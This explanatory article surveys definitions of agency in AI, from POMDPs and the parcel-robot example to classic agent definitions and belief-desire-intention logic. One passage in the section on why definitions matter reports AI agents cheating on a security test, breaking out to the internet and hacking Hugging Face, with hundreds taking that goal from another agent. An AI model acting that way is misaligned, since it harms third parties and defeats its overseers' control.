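# What makes an AI system an agent: environment models, memory, beliefs, preferences, planning and decisions

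## What are the parts of an agent, and what do the terms mean?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue some goal. Philosophers and economists use the word in much the same sense, mostly for people and firms. AI researchers apply it to chess programs, warehouse robots and, in recent years, language models that run in a loop, call other software and work at a task over many steps. They also describe these systems in words normally used for people, saying that a robot *believes* the corridor is clear, a program *plans* an attack, or an assistant *wants* to finish the job. Each of these words has at least one precise technical definition, and usually several that conflict. A system can meet some of these definitions without meeting others. For example, a program may keep detailed notes of everything that happened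 to it but never plan.

### The loop of observation and action

Nearly every formal treatment distinguishes an agent from its environment, which is everything outside the agent that it can affect or observe. The agent receives an observation and acts, the environment changes, and the agent receives another observation. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Agents Situated in Environments*, lists what the agent's next action can depend on: its prior knowledge, its past interactions with the environment, its goals or preferences, and the basic actions it can carry out. This list is broad enough to fit a thermostat, a team of mobile robots or a whole society, all of which the textbook counts as agents.

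*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), writes the loop as two machines wired to each other. The environment has an internal state *s*. The agent has an internal state *m*, for memory. In each round the environment's state gives off an observation, obs(*s*). The agent updates its memory with that observation, by a rule Φ_agent, and the new memory fixes an action. The environment then updates its own state with the action, by a rule Φ_env. In one line:

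*s*_next = Φ_env( *s*, act( Φ_agent( *m*, obs(*s*) ) ) )

The agent has access to *s* only through obs(*s*), which causes most of the difficulty of acting well. The essay also notes that the set-up is symmetrical. A room acts on a thermostat just as a thermostat acts on a room, and nothing in the equation marks one of them as the agent. The loop alone is therefore too weak a definition. The definition also needs the phrase "in pursuit of something", and most of the disagreement among definitions is about what that phrase means.

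Language models fit the loop, but where the agent ends depends on whether it includes the software around the model. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. Ordinary software, often called a scaffold, builds a text prompt from the user's goal, a description of the available tools and the earlier observations. The model writes some reasoning and names an action. The scaffold reads that text, runs the tool and adds the output to the prompt as the next observation, repeating the cycle until a stopping condition holds. The scaffold, not the model, determines which tools exist, what counts as success and when to halt, and a change in the prompt's format can make a reliable system unstable. The term *language-model agent* covers the model and the scaffold together, so the stored notes and the stopping rule are parts of the agent. If the agent were the model alone,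 the scaffold would belong to the environment.

### Acting when the state is hidden

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with a robot in an office building. Its sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner, and its wheels sometimes overshoot. It may be nearly certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but unable to tell which from where it stands. If it acted only on its latest observation, it would do the same thing in every place that looks the same, so to do better it has to use its past observations and actions.

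The *history* is the full sequence of actions and observations up to now, *h*ₜ = (*a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, *o*₂, …, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ), and it is empty before the first step. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that gives the next action for every history the agent could encounter; π(*a* | *h*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* after history *h*. A policy does not specify how the agent chooses the action.

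The standard model of this predicament is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has six parts:

- the states *s* that the environment can be in, which the agent cannot see directly;
- the actions *a* open to the agent;
- the observations *o* it can receive;
- a transition rule *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that the environment moves to state *s*′ when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*;
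- an observation rule *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*), the probability of observing *o* after action *a* has led to state *s*′;
- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*), the number the agent scores for taking action *a* in state *s*.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so anything about the past that still matters must already be in the state. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can on average, often with later rewards counted at a discount. (Whether such a number deserves to be called the agent's preference is a separate matter, and utility theory has its own conditions for that.)

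Kaelbling and colleagues point out that actions generally both change the agent's situation and give it information, so there is no separate category here for actions that gather information. For example, a robot that stops to ask the way also arrives later, and a robot that crashes into a wall also learns that the corridor is a dead end.

### A robot looking for a parcel

A smaller example has all six parts and can be worked by hand. A robot must fetch a parcel that is equally likely to be in room A or room B. It can take a reading, which indicates the right room 80% of the time, enter a room, or give up.

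| Action | If the parcel is in A | If the parcel is in B | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a reading | −1; the reading names A with probability 0.8, B with 0.2 | −1; the reading names B with probability 0.8, A with 0.2 | the task goes on |
| Enter room A | +10 | −20 | the task ends |
| Enter room B | −20 | +10 | the task ends |
| Give up | 0 | 0 | the task ends |

The hidden state is the parcel's room. Under the transition rule, a reading leaves the parcel where it is, and every other action ends the task. The observation rule is the pair of probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The readings are independent given the parcel's room, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the next. A scanner with a bent aerial that repeated the same mistake every time would break this condition, and a second reading from it would add no information.

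The puzzle is a milder variant of the tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues use to illustrate their method. An agent faces two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Listening gives a reward of −1 and correctly indicates where the tiger is 85% of the time. Opening the door without the tiger gives +10, and opening the door with the tiger gives −100. The agent cannot walk away, and the game restarts each time it opens a door.

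### The world, the model and the belief

The *world* includes the parcel's actual location and the scanner's actual error rate. The robot's software contains a transition rule and an observation rule, including the figure 0.8. Together, these rules form its *world model*, which is its account of what leads to what. The software also stores a probability for each room, initially 0.5 and 0.5. This is its *belief state*, a probability distribution over the hidden states given the history. Each reading changes the belief state, by Bayes's rule if the robot calculates correctly, but doesn't change the world model.

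Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes an agent's goal from its world model with the example of a drone that delivers pizza. The drone's goal is harmless, but its world model is a map that wrongly labels a highway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. Following the map more carefully would not prevent this.

The parcel robot can go wrong in the same way. Suppose its scanner has aged and is now right only 60% of the time, but the software still uses 0.8. The robot will then give every reading too much weight, even though its arithmetic is correct. An unlucky reading is a different problem. Even if 0.8 is accurate, the scanner reports the wrong room one time in five, and the robot then raises its probability for that room, as it should given that evidence. More readings will usually correct that error, but they won't correct the false figure in the software.

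It is easy to miss the distinction in the POMDP literature because the same letters do both jobs. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the agent starts with "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics", so their *T* and *O* describe the world and the agent's calculations at once. Levine drops the assumption. Once a policy is fixed, the agent's model gives a probability to every complete run τ of states, actions and observations. With the symbols used above, and *b*₀ for the belief at the start, it is

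*Q*_π(τ) = *b*₀(*s*₀) × ∏ₜ π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ₋₁) *T*(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ) *O*(*o*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

If *T*, *O* and *b*₀ are the ones in the agent's software, this is what the agent expects to happen under its policy. If they are the true ones, this is how often each run actually happens, which matches the agent's expectations only when its model is right.

Whoever writes the problem down has some choice over how much goes into the model and how much into the belief. As Levine notes, an agent that is unsure how the world works can treat what it doesn't know as part of the hidden state. The parcel robot would then have four states to consider instead of two (A with a good scanner, A with an aged one, and likewise for B), and it could gradually learn about the scanner as well as the parcel from its readings.

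### Why the definitions matter

A designer can build the parcel robot without settling whether it *really* believes anything, because the designer types in the numbers. When a system's internals come from training, no one has typed them in, so whether the system has goals and beliefs of its own matters in practice.

One reason it matters whether a system is an agent is that this helps us predict what it will do. Levine proposes rewiring a thermostat so that it switches on an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room cools, the thermostat runs the air conditioner, and the room gets even colder. It would be wrong to expect the thermostat to find another way to keep the room warm. *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses this contrast to formally define agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when the way their actions influence the world changes. The opposite mistake is to expect fixed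 responses from a system that will look for another way to reach its goal. In July 2026, as Farrar (2026) recounts in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, AI agents from OpenAI that were trying to cheat on a security test got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. According to Levine, hundreds of agents adopted that goal, and they got it from another AI agent rather than from a person.

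The definitions matter less than one might expect for the other practical question, who is responsible for damage. California's Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm", whether or not it had goals. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column of October 2026, finds that US consumer-protection liability likewise covers the actions of a company's autonomous agents, though criminal hacking laws may not. Three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whose proposal Farrar describes, would sort AI systems roughly as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves, by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held to account for them, neither of which depends on what the system believes or wants.

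But the California statute still allows evidence about causation and foreseeability, and what a developer could have foreseen depends heavily on what the system was disposed to pursue. Delegation makes this harder. Jordi Weinstock, one of the three Harvard researchers, describes an agent that splits a task among thousands of subagents, and then no human can easily reconstruct who decided what.

### Outward behaviour and inner organisation

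Definitions of agency, belief, preference and planning come in two kinds. *Behavioural* definitions are based on what a system does across the situations it meets. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a thing behaves like an agent when it steers events away from the course they would have taken without it, and the more specific the target it hits, the more agent-like the behaviour. *Structural* definitions are based on how the system produces its actions. The essay's working hypothesis is that an agent has three components: a world model, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes, and a representation of values used to choose among those outcomes.

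Behavioural and structural definitions can disagree because different mechanisms can produce identical behaviour. *Behavior versus structure*, a short explanatory page from the same line of research, compares *x* + *x* with 2*x*, and two sorting algorithms that return the same sorted list by different steps. Similarly, one parcel robot might work out its action from the model and the belief state, while another looks it up in a table that lists an action for every possible sequence of readings. If both follow the same policy, a purely behavioural definition has to treat them alike, but a structural one can count only the first as an agent. With two possible readings at each step, the table needs more than a million rows to cover sequences of twenty readings, which is why the essay suggests screening out such tables by limiting the length of a system's description.

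The difference matters in cases that haven't been observed yet. If someone fits a better scanner, the first robot needs one new number, while the table has to be rewritten. *Behavior versus structure* claims that agent-like behaviour on some inputs may not carry over to others, but that agent-like structure guarantees it will. The first claim seems right, but the second is too strong if it means the agent will succeed. The pizza drone may still deliver to the highway even if nothing is wrong with its planner or its goal.

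Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object to behavioural definitions for a different reason. They argue that if outward behaviour is the only evidence for agency, it becomes the definition of agency, and people will assign responsibility to systems that merely imitate agents. They propose a structural requirement instead. A system's past activity must change the rule by which it transforms its inputs, so memory under a fixed rule is not enough. They claim only that this condition is necessary. On their account a thermostat fails it, whereas the textbook that counts a thermostat as an agent says its preferences are built into it by design.

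Structural tests have a problem too, because someone must decide how to describe the system's internals. Kagan and colleagues place "classical on/off thermostats" among the memoryless systems and "Bang Bang thermostats" among those with an internal state, although engineers commonly use both names for the same kind of device. Behavioural tests don't require a description of the internals, but someone must choose which situations to test, and a lookup table can pass any finite set of them. Whether good enough behaviour across a wide enough range of situations requires a particular internal structure is a mathematical question, and some theorems address whether it requires a world model.

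## How did earlier researchers tell an agent from an ordinary program?

By the mid-1990s researchers were using the word "agent" for everything from email filters to air-traffic control systems. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) warned in their survey of the new field, *Intelligent agents*, that "agent" might become a "noise" term, abused and misused until it confused researchers. They repeated the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses mainstream AI. In *Software agents*, an overview from the same decade, Nwana complained that overuse of the word hid how varied the work was.

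Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten existing definitions of an agent. They suspected that each was based on the examples its writer had in mind, which would explain why the definitions overlap so little. One required action in the real world and so excluded all software, while another covered only programs that hold dialogues and negotiate or coordinate the transfer of information.

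Franklin and Graesser repeatedly used the example of a payroll program, which takes in data, works out the wages and stops. They also considered a thermostat and two spell checkers, one that runs only when the writer asks for it and one that corrects mistakes as the writer types. Most people would hesitate to call the payroll program an agent, so a definition that includes it is probably too broad to separate agents from ordinary programs.

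### Anything that senses and acts

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used AI textbook, define an agent as anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as limbs or motors. A thermostat meets this definition. Franklin and Graesser point out that the payroll program does too, if its environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output. On that reading, every program is an agent.

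This definition doesn't mention goals. Russell and Norvig introduce them separately, when they define a *rational* agent as one that takes the action it can expect to score best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived and what its designer built in. An outside observer sets the measure, and the agent need not represent it. For example, they treat a calculator's square-root function as a simple agent that perceives keystrokes and acts by displaying a number. It performs very well without storing a goal. On this account, "in pursuit of something" describes how people judge the system and implies nothing about what is inside it.

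Russell and Norvig have a stricter concept, autonomy, which is the extent to which a system's own experience determines its behaviour. Suppose a clockmaker knows that a customer will fly from California to Australia on a certain date, and builds in a mechanism that resets the hands at the right moment. The clock will show the correct time, but the intelligence seems to belong to the clockmaker. A thermostat is slightly more autonomous than this clock because it responds to the actual temperature, although its designer fixed the response. Russell and Norvig want a good agent to be autonomous, but a system can lack autonomy and still be an agent.

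### Goals in a changing environment

In *Artificial life meets entertainment* (1995), Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab defines autonomous agents as computational systems that sense and act autonomously in a complex, dynamic environment, and so "realize a set of goals or tasks for which they are designed". Franklin and Graesser were not sure that this definition excludes a payroll program.

*Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (Maes, 1994) contrasts agents with traditional AI systems that deal with their problem domain only through a human operator. The operator notices a problem, describes it to the system in symbols, and carries out the answer. The payroll program works much like this, and so does a spell checker that waits for a click. An agent has to monitor its surroundings and work out for itself which problem to deal with next. The continuous spell checker does this in a small way.

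The thermostat is harder to classify. Maes allows a goal to be a state to reach, a reward to maximise or an internal need to keep within bounds, and holding a temperature resembles the last of these. But it is unclear whether a heated room is a complex enough environment to meet the definition.

Maes doesn't require a goal to be stored in any particular part of the system. One of Maes's examples is a robot, built by Maja Matarić, that follows walls. One module steers it towards the wall when the distance is above a threshold, and another steers it away when the distance is below a threshold. Neither module is programmed to follow walls, but together they make the robot do so reliably.

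### The payroll test

Franklin and Graesser's own definition has more conditions. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time. It acts to pursue its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later.

Franklin and Graesser don't count the payroll program as an agent because its output would not normally affect what it senses later. It also doesn't act over time, since it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. They reject the on-demand spell checker for the same reasons, but think that the continuous one "might well be an agent". Both checkers do the same task, so the task alone doesn't determine whether a program is an agent.

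The phrase "its own agenda" does little to separate agents from ordinary programs, because Franklin and Graesser count goals that a designer built in. A thermostat's agenda is to hold the temperature, and by the same reasoning a payroll program's agenda is to get the wages right. The distinction therefore depends on the two other conditions, that a system acts over time and that its actions affect what it senses later, and neither reliably excludes ordinary programs. A payroll program that adds up each employee's pay over the year will read its own earlier output the following month. Franklin and Graesser themselves ask, about another definition, what to make of a payroll program that "called itself on a certain day of the month". A program with both features would come close to passing their test, though it would hardly seem more like an agent than a payroll program without them.

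Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent includes thermostats and bacteria. They accept this as a risk of proposing any definition, writing that "Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes." But they also state that every agent, by their definition, is reactive, autonomous, goal-oriented and temporally continuous. They explain "goal-oriented" as meaning that the system "does not simply act in response to the environment". A thermostat simply acts in response to its environment, so it lacks a property that they say every agent has.

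They also make agency depend on the surroundings, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in a dark room. Russell and Norvig's phrase "can be viewed as" is looser, because a system qualifies if it senses and acts in at least one environment.

### The weak notion and the strong notion

Wooldridge and Jennings distinguish two uses of the word. In the *weak notion*, which they thought fairly uncontentious, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

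- *autonomy*: it operates without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- *social ability*: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language;
- *reactivity*: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time;
- *pro-activeness*: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, and doesn't only respond to events.

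Autonomy here means much less than it does for Russell and Norvig, since a system can run unattended for years and learn nothing.

Franklin and Graesser asked whether a payroll program with a graphical interface and a primitive communication language would count as an agent under the weak notion. Wooldridge explains in his introductory chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, why these additions would not be enough. Computers routinely exchange data without having social ability in the intended sense, which involves negotiating and cooperating with others who have their own goals.

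Pro-activeness is also more demanding than it looks. Every procedure is goal-directed in a sense, because it is written to produce a certain result under certain conditions. But it is useful only if those conditions hold while it runs and the result is still worth having when it finishes. In a changing environment, an agent has to notice when either is no longer true, without reconsidering so often that it never finishes anything. Wooldridge regarded striking this balance as an essentially open problem.

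The same group of researchers gave conflicting answers about whether a thermostat is an agent. Wooldridge writes out its two rules (if it is too cold, turn the heating on; if the temperature is fine, turn it off) and counts it as an agent, along with every other control system. In *Applications of Intelligent Agents*, Jennings and Wooldridge also count it as an agent, together with xbiff, a small Unix program that watches a mailbox and changes an icon when mail arrives. They add that neither is an *intelligent* agent, which must also be responsive, proactive and social. In *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) use the same two examples but deny that either is an agent, for the same reason. They disagree only about the label, since all three works draw the same line between thermostats and flexible systems. The continuous spell checker is similar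 to xbiff, so it probably belongs with the thermostat.

In the table below, an asterisk marks a verdict that the definition's authors gave, in the same work or a later one. The other verdicts are inferred from the definitions' wording, and some are less certain than others.

| Definition | Thermostat | Payroll program | Spell checker on demand | Continuous spell checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | yes | yes | yes | yes |
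| Maes | unclear | probably not | probably not | probably |
| Franklin and Graesser | yes* | no* | no* | perhaps* |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, all four weak properties | no* | no | no | probably not |

The *strong notion* keeps the four properties and adds mental attitudes. Researchers who use it conceive of the system, or build it, in terms usually applied to people, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Lind (2001), in *Issues in Agent-oriented Software Engineering*, takes this to mean that the program must explicitly represent its beliefs and desires, so one has to look inside the program to check, whereas the weak notion depends only on observable properties. This reading is stricter than Wooldridge and Jennings's original wording, "conceptualised or implemented", under which it may be enough that people find it natural to describe the system in mental terms.

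*Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, an earlier version of the survey, first considers defining an agent by autonomous, rational action, but even a transistor would qualify. It then considers restricting the word to "high-level" systems that reason with symbols. This excludes transistors and thermostats, but also the robots of Rodney Brooks, which performed impressive tasks without any such reasoning. The paper therefore settles on the view that an agent is a system most conveniently described as having beliefs, desires and other mental attitudes, an idea taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

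Wooldridge and Jennings sort these attitudes into two groups. *Information attitudes*, which are belief and knowledge, concern what the agent takes the world to be like. *Pro-attitudes* guide its actions, and include desire, intention, obligation, commitment and choice. They think it reasonable that any description of an agent should contain at least one of each, because a rational agent bases its choices on its information.

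The parcel robot shows why one group is not enough. Suppose its readings have raised its probability that the parcel is in room A to 0.8. That probability alone gives the robot no reason to go anywhere, because it would have reason to favour room A if it wanted the parcel, but room B if its job were to keep away from the parcel. A robot that wanted the parcel but had no information about the rooms would have no basis for choosing between them.

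This requirement excludes little by itself, because one can describe a thermostat's temperature reading as an information attitude and its set point as a pro-attitude. Theorists who want a stricter requirement have to say which attitudes an agent needs and how they fit together. The belief-desire-intention school, for example, does this with one information attitude (belief) and two pro-attitudes (desire and intention).

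### Five kinds of agent

Russell and Norvig's broad definition covers very different machines, so they also classify agents by what their programs contain. The third edition of their chapter describes four basic kinds and explains how to turn any of them into a learning agent.

A *simple reflex agent* chooses each action using only its current observation and fixed rules. One example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks up dirt if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. This works because the cleaner can sense both the dirt and its own location. Without the location sensor, it can't tell which way to go from a clean square. If its rule is to move left and it is on the left-hand square, it will stay there forever. If it chose a direction by coin flip instead, it would reach the other square in two steps on average.

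A *model-based reflex agent* adds an internal state that tracks what it can't currently see, and it needs a world model to update that state. The state can be as small as the previous camera frame, which is enough for an automated taxi to detect two red lights coming on together and tell that the car in front is braking. But this kind of agent still chooses its actions by fixed rules.

A *goal-based agent* adds a description of desirable situations and uses its model to work out which actions lead to them. At a junction, the taxi needs to know the passenger's destination as well as its own location to decide which way to turn. Like the parcel robot that works out its actions instead of looking them up, this taxi is easy to change. When it rains, it updates its information about its brakes, and all the behaviour that depends on that information adjusts.

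Goals only divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, but several routes may reach the destination, some faster and some safer. A *utility-based agent* scores the outcomes, so it can trade speed against safety and weigh a likely but minor success against an unlikely but important one.

A *learning agent* can use any of these designs to select actions. A critic compares the results with a fixed standard, and a learning element uses this feedback to modify the part that selects actions. A problem generator suggests experiments. For example, if the taxi swerves across three lanes and other drivers swear at it, the learning element can form a rule against such swerves. Russell and Norvig insist that the standard should lie outside the agent, so that the agent cannot change it to suit its own behaviour.

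The parcel robot could take any of these forms. As a simple reflex agent, it would enter whichever room the latest reading indicated. A model-based version would keep a running probability and enter a room once that probability passed a fixed threshold. A goal-based version would look for a series of actions that ends with it holding the parcel, but the goal alone wouldn't determine how many readings it should take. To decide that, it would need the numbers in the reward table, which would make it utility-based. A learning version could also revise the figure of 0.8 as it found out which readings had been right.

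Some researchers reserve the word "agent" for more sophisticated designs. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, say that an agent must be able to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably take the action with the highest expected utility. They note that this is closest to Russell and Norvig's utility-based agent. They set aside thermostats and a biologist's proposal that a traumatic memory is an agent because it maintains itself against attempts to suppress it. They are interested in the kind of agency that people show when they deliberate, and they don't claim that theirs is the only correct concept of agency.

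Their result depends on this choice. They argue that a purely quantum system can't be an agent, mainly because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. Building a model requires copying information from the environment, and comparing actions requires copying the model. A simple reflex agent neither builds a model nor compares actions, so this part of the argument doesn't apply to it. Russell and Norvig would call such an agent rational under certain conditions. In those conditions, no other agent can be expected to do better than their reflex vacuum cleaner, although it has "no idea what its utility function is".

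### A tool for analysis

The uneven verdicts on thermostats and payroll programs would not be a problem for Russell and Norvig, who regard the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. One can treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but this hardly helps anyone understand the calculator. Similarly, they say a taxi should treat another vehicle as an agent, rather than as an object that obeys the laws of physics, if the vehicle's behaviour is best described as maximising some measure whose value depends on what the taxi does.

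Franklin and Graesser largely agree. They write that only mathematical concepts have sharp boundaries, and they knew their own definition would fail in borderline cases. They hoped it would still let researchers name kinds of agent less ambiguously by starting from a broad class and adding properties such as mobility or learning.

Lind goes further and proposes a "very weak" notion, under which the designer of a system decides which of its parts are agents, however simple they are. Lind has found that deciding whether a part is an agent can be "quite annoying" when two designers disagree. Lind argues that treating every part to which one can ascribe beliefs or goals as an agent avoids this problem and gives a clearer design. This suits people dividing up a program they are about to write. It is less useful for a system whose behaviour comes from training, because deciding to call it an agent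 doesn't help us predict whether it will look for another way to its goal when the first one fails.

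## How does the belief-desire-intention theory define an agent?

Under the belief-desire-intention (BDI) theory, an agent has beliefs about its surroundings, desires about how they should be, and intentions, which are courses of action it has settled on and doesn't reconsider at every step. A thermostat arguably has beliefs and desires, but it has no intentions because it never settles on a course of action. By the end of the 1990s, according to Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, BDI was perhaps the best-known and most thoroughly studied model of practical reasoning among researchers on agent theories and languages.

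### Why beliefs and desires are not enough

The theory comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Bratman argued that intentions have a role distinct from those of beliefs and desires. Most earlier philosophical theories had reduced intentions to beliefs and desires, so that intending to visit London might just be wanting to go and expecting to. Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) summarises Bratman's view of an intention as a partial plan that the agent is committed to carrying out.

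One difference is that desires may conflict. A person can rationally want to spend the evening at the cinema and also want to spend it finishing a report. But someone who *intends* to do both, knowing that there is time for only one, has made a mistake.

The difference is even clearer when two options are equally good. Suppose two equally short corridors lead to the room where the parcel robot expects to find its parcel. Its beliefs and rewards favour neither corridor, so they can't explain why it is heading for the left one. But once it has settled on the left corridor, it can make further plans based on that choice, such as asking someone to unlock the door at the end.

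Bratman gives intentions three roles in an agent's reasoning. The agent has to work out how to carry out an intention. The intention also rules out incompatible options. Finally, the agent keeps track of whether its attempts succeed, and is disposed to try again if they fail. These roles save effort for an agent with limited time, which would otherwise have to reconsider everything at each step. *The Will*, a philosophical essay, adds that people's intentions persist partly because people value being steadfast, whereas a machine's designer has to supply the persistence. The essay treats a person's intention itself as "cold", but holds that recalling it can produce a desire to see it through.

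### When an agent may drop a goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned these ideas into logic by specifying when an agent may give up a goal. Their central concept is the *persistent goal*. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out its definition in full. In a simpler notation, with B for what the agent believes and C for what it chooses, an agent has a persistent goal that φ if

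C(φ later) ∧ B(not yet φ) ∧ [ C(φ later) holds until B(φ) ∨ B(never φ) ].

The agent has chosen that φ will be true later, and it believes that φ isn't true yet. The last clause adds the commitment that the agent cannot stop choosing φ until it believes either that φ is now true or that φ never will be. Cohen and Levesque call this *fanatical* commitment. They also allow a *relativised* kind, in which the agent may drop the goal for another specified reason, such as learning that the customer no longer wants the parcel.

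An intention to perform an action is a persistent goal in which the agent is committed to having done the action immediately after believing it was about to do so. This excludes accidents. If the robot intends to enter room A but skids through the door while it believes it is driving past, it has not done what it intended.

This definition reduces intention to belief and choice, which seems to be what Bratman argued against. Rao and Georgeff object to it partly for this reason and treat intention as a basic attitude instead. But the disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Cohen and Levesque equate an intention with a pattern in how the agent's choices change over time, not with whatever the agent believes and wants at one moment. Their definition therefore still captures Bratman's point that intentions persist.

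The definition has other problems, which the computer scientist Munindar Singh identified in 1992 and Creel and colleagues tried to fix. One is that an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. A persistent goal requires the agent to believe that the goal isn't yet true, but an agent that has just taken a reading already believes that it has taken one, so the parcel robot's second reading would be unintentional. Creel and colleagues reply that an agent should intend an action for the sake of an outcome, and that the outcome differs each time. A lumberjack wants each stroke to deepen the cut, and the robot wants each reading to add evidence it doesn't have yet.

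Singh also pointed out that an agent couldn't pursue two intentions at once unless it knew beforehand exactly how to interleave their steps. Creel and colleagues responded by separating weak intentions, which concern the future and need no complete plan, from strong ones, for which the agent believes it has a plan that will work now. This distinction fits Bratman's view of intentions as partial plans better than the original definition did.

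Singh's remaining objection is that a theorem in the original theory doesn't require the agent to do anything. Under this theorem, an agent's persistent goal will come true if the agent is never wrong about whether it has achieved the goal and doesn't come to believe the goal is impossible. Creel and colleagues add an assumption that agents don't put off acting on their commitments forever.

### Three kinds of commitment

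Rao and Georgeff represent an agent's beliefs as a set of possible worlds. Each world is a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent. The agent believes whatever is true in all of these worlds. If it doesn't know which state the world is in, it has several trees. Before taking any readings, the parcel robot has some trees in which the parcel is in room A and others in which it is in room B.

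Goals and intentions have their own sets of worlds. A goal world is a belief world with some branches pruned, leaving futures the agent wants. An intention world is a goal world pruned further, leaving the futures the agent has committed to. As with beliefs, the agent intends whatever is true in all its intention worlds. Because the worlds are pruned in this way, an agent can intend only what it has as a goal, and can have as a goal only what it believes to be an option.

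The logic can then describe agents that differ in how firmly they hold to an intention:

| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention to bring about φ until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes φ |
| Single-minded | it believes φ, or no longer believes that φ is an option |
| Open-minded | it believes φ, or no longer has φ as a goal |

An agent can intend only what it believes to be an option, but a blindly committed agent can't drop an intention because it has become hopeless. It can follow both rules only if it never learns that the intention is hopeless. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, accordingly describe such an agent as one that "denies any changes to its beliefs or desires" that conflict with its commitments.

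Rao and Georgeff say that Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent corresponds to a single-minded agent whose beliefs are true. But the two definitions give different results when an agent is unsure whether it can succeed. Suppose the robot thinks that someone may have taken the parcel out of the building. It has to keep its goal under Cohen and Levesque's definition, because it doesn't believe that success is impossible, but it has to drop the intention in Rao and Georgeff's logic, because no branch leads to the parcel in some of its belief worlds. Rao and Georgeff's requirement seems too strict, since people often intend to do things that they aren't sure they can do.

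Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has achieved what it intended. This conclusion follows even if the agent never acts, because by one axiom every intention ends at some point, and blind commitment allows it to end only when the agent believes it has succeeded. Singh found the same weakness in Cohen and Levesque's theorem, and Rao and Georgeff acknowledge it in their own. They then prove a more useful result, that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has succeeded if it performs only intended actions and, after acting, still holds the beliefs it had about their results, as one would expect in a world without surprises. To show that the agent has in fact succeeded, they must also assume that its beliefs are true.

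### The pain of having a tooth filled

A patient who intends to have a tooth filled may be sure that it will hurt without intending the pain. A theory of intention should allow for this, but belief-desire-intention logics can easily imply that the patient intends the pain too.

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent can choose only worlds that it believes possible. If a patient chooses to have a tooth filled and believes that fillings always hurt, every world she chooses includes pain, so she chooses the pain too. Cohen and Levesque reply that the pain need not be a *persistent* goal, which she would keep until she believed that she had achieved it or never would. If she stopped believing that fillings hurt, she would stop choosing the pain. Rao and Georgeff object that this doesn't help if she never stops believing it.

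Their own solution is to loosen the connection between beliefs and goals. Each belief world must have a matching goal world, but some goal worlds can match no belief world. If the filling is painless in one of these extra worlds, then pain isn't true in all her goal worlds, so it isn't one of her goals. The same holds for intentions. She can still use her belief about the pain when she plans, for instance by taking a strong painkiller with her.

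This shows that the logic permits her to intend the filling without intending the pain. It doesn't explain what makes the pain unintended, because whether she intends it in the model depends on which extra worlds the modeller includes. Bratman's idea that agents track whether they succeed gives a better explanation. If the anaesthetic works and she feels nothing, she won't look for another way to feel pain, but if the filling falls out, she will probably go back to the dentist.

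### The interpreter

Programmers built BDI systems before the logics existed in this form. Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, describe a mobile robot whose software explicitly represents its beliefs, desires and intentions, so that it can reason about them. The design became known as the Procedural Reasoning System, and many later BDI systems follow it. The programmer supplies a library of plans, and an interpreter repeats a cycle:

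1. It looks at new events and finds the plans in the library that match them.
2. It chooses among those plans.
3. It adds the chosen plan to the agent's intentions.
4. It carries out the next step of an intention.
5. It collects new events from the environment.
6. It removes intentions that the agent has achieved or can no longer achieve.

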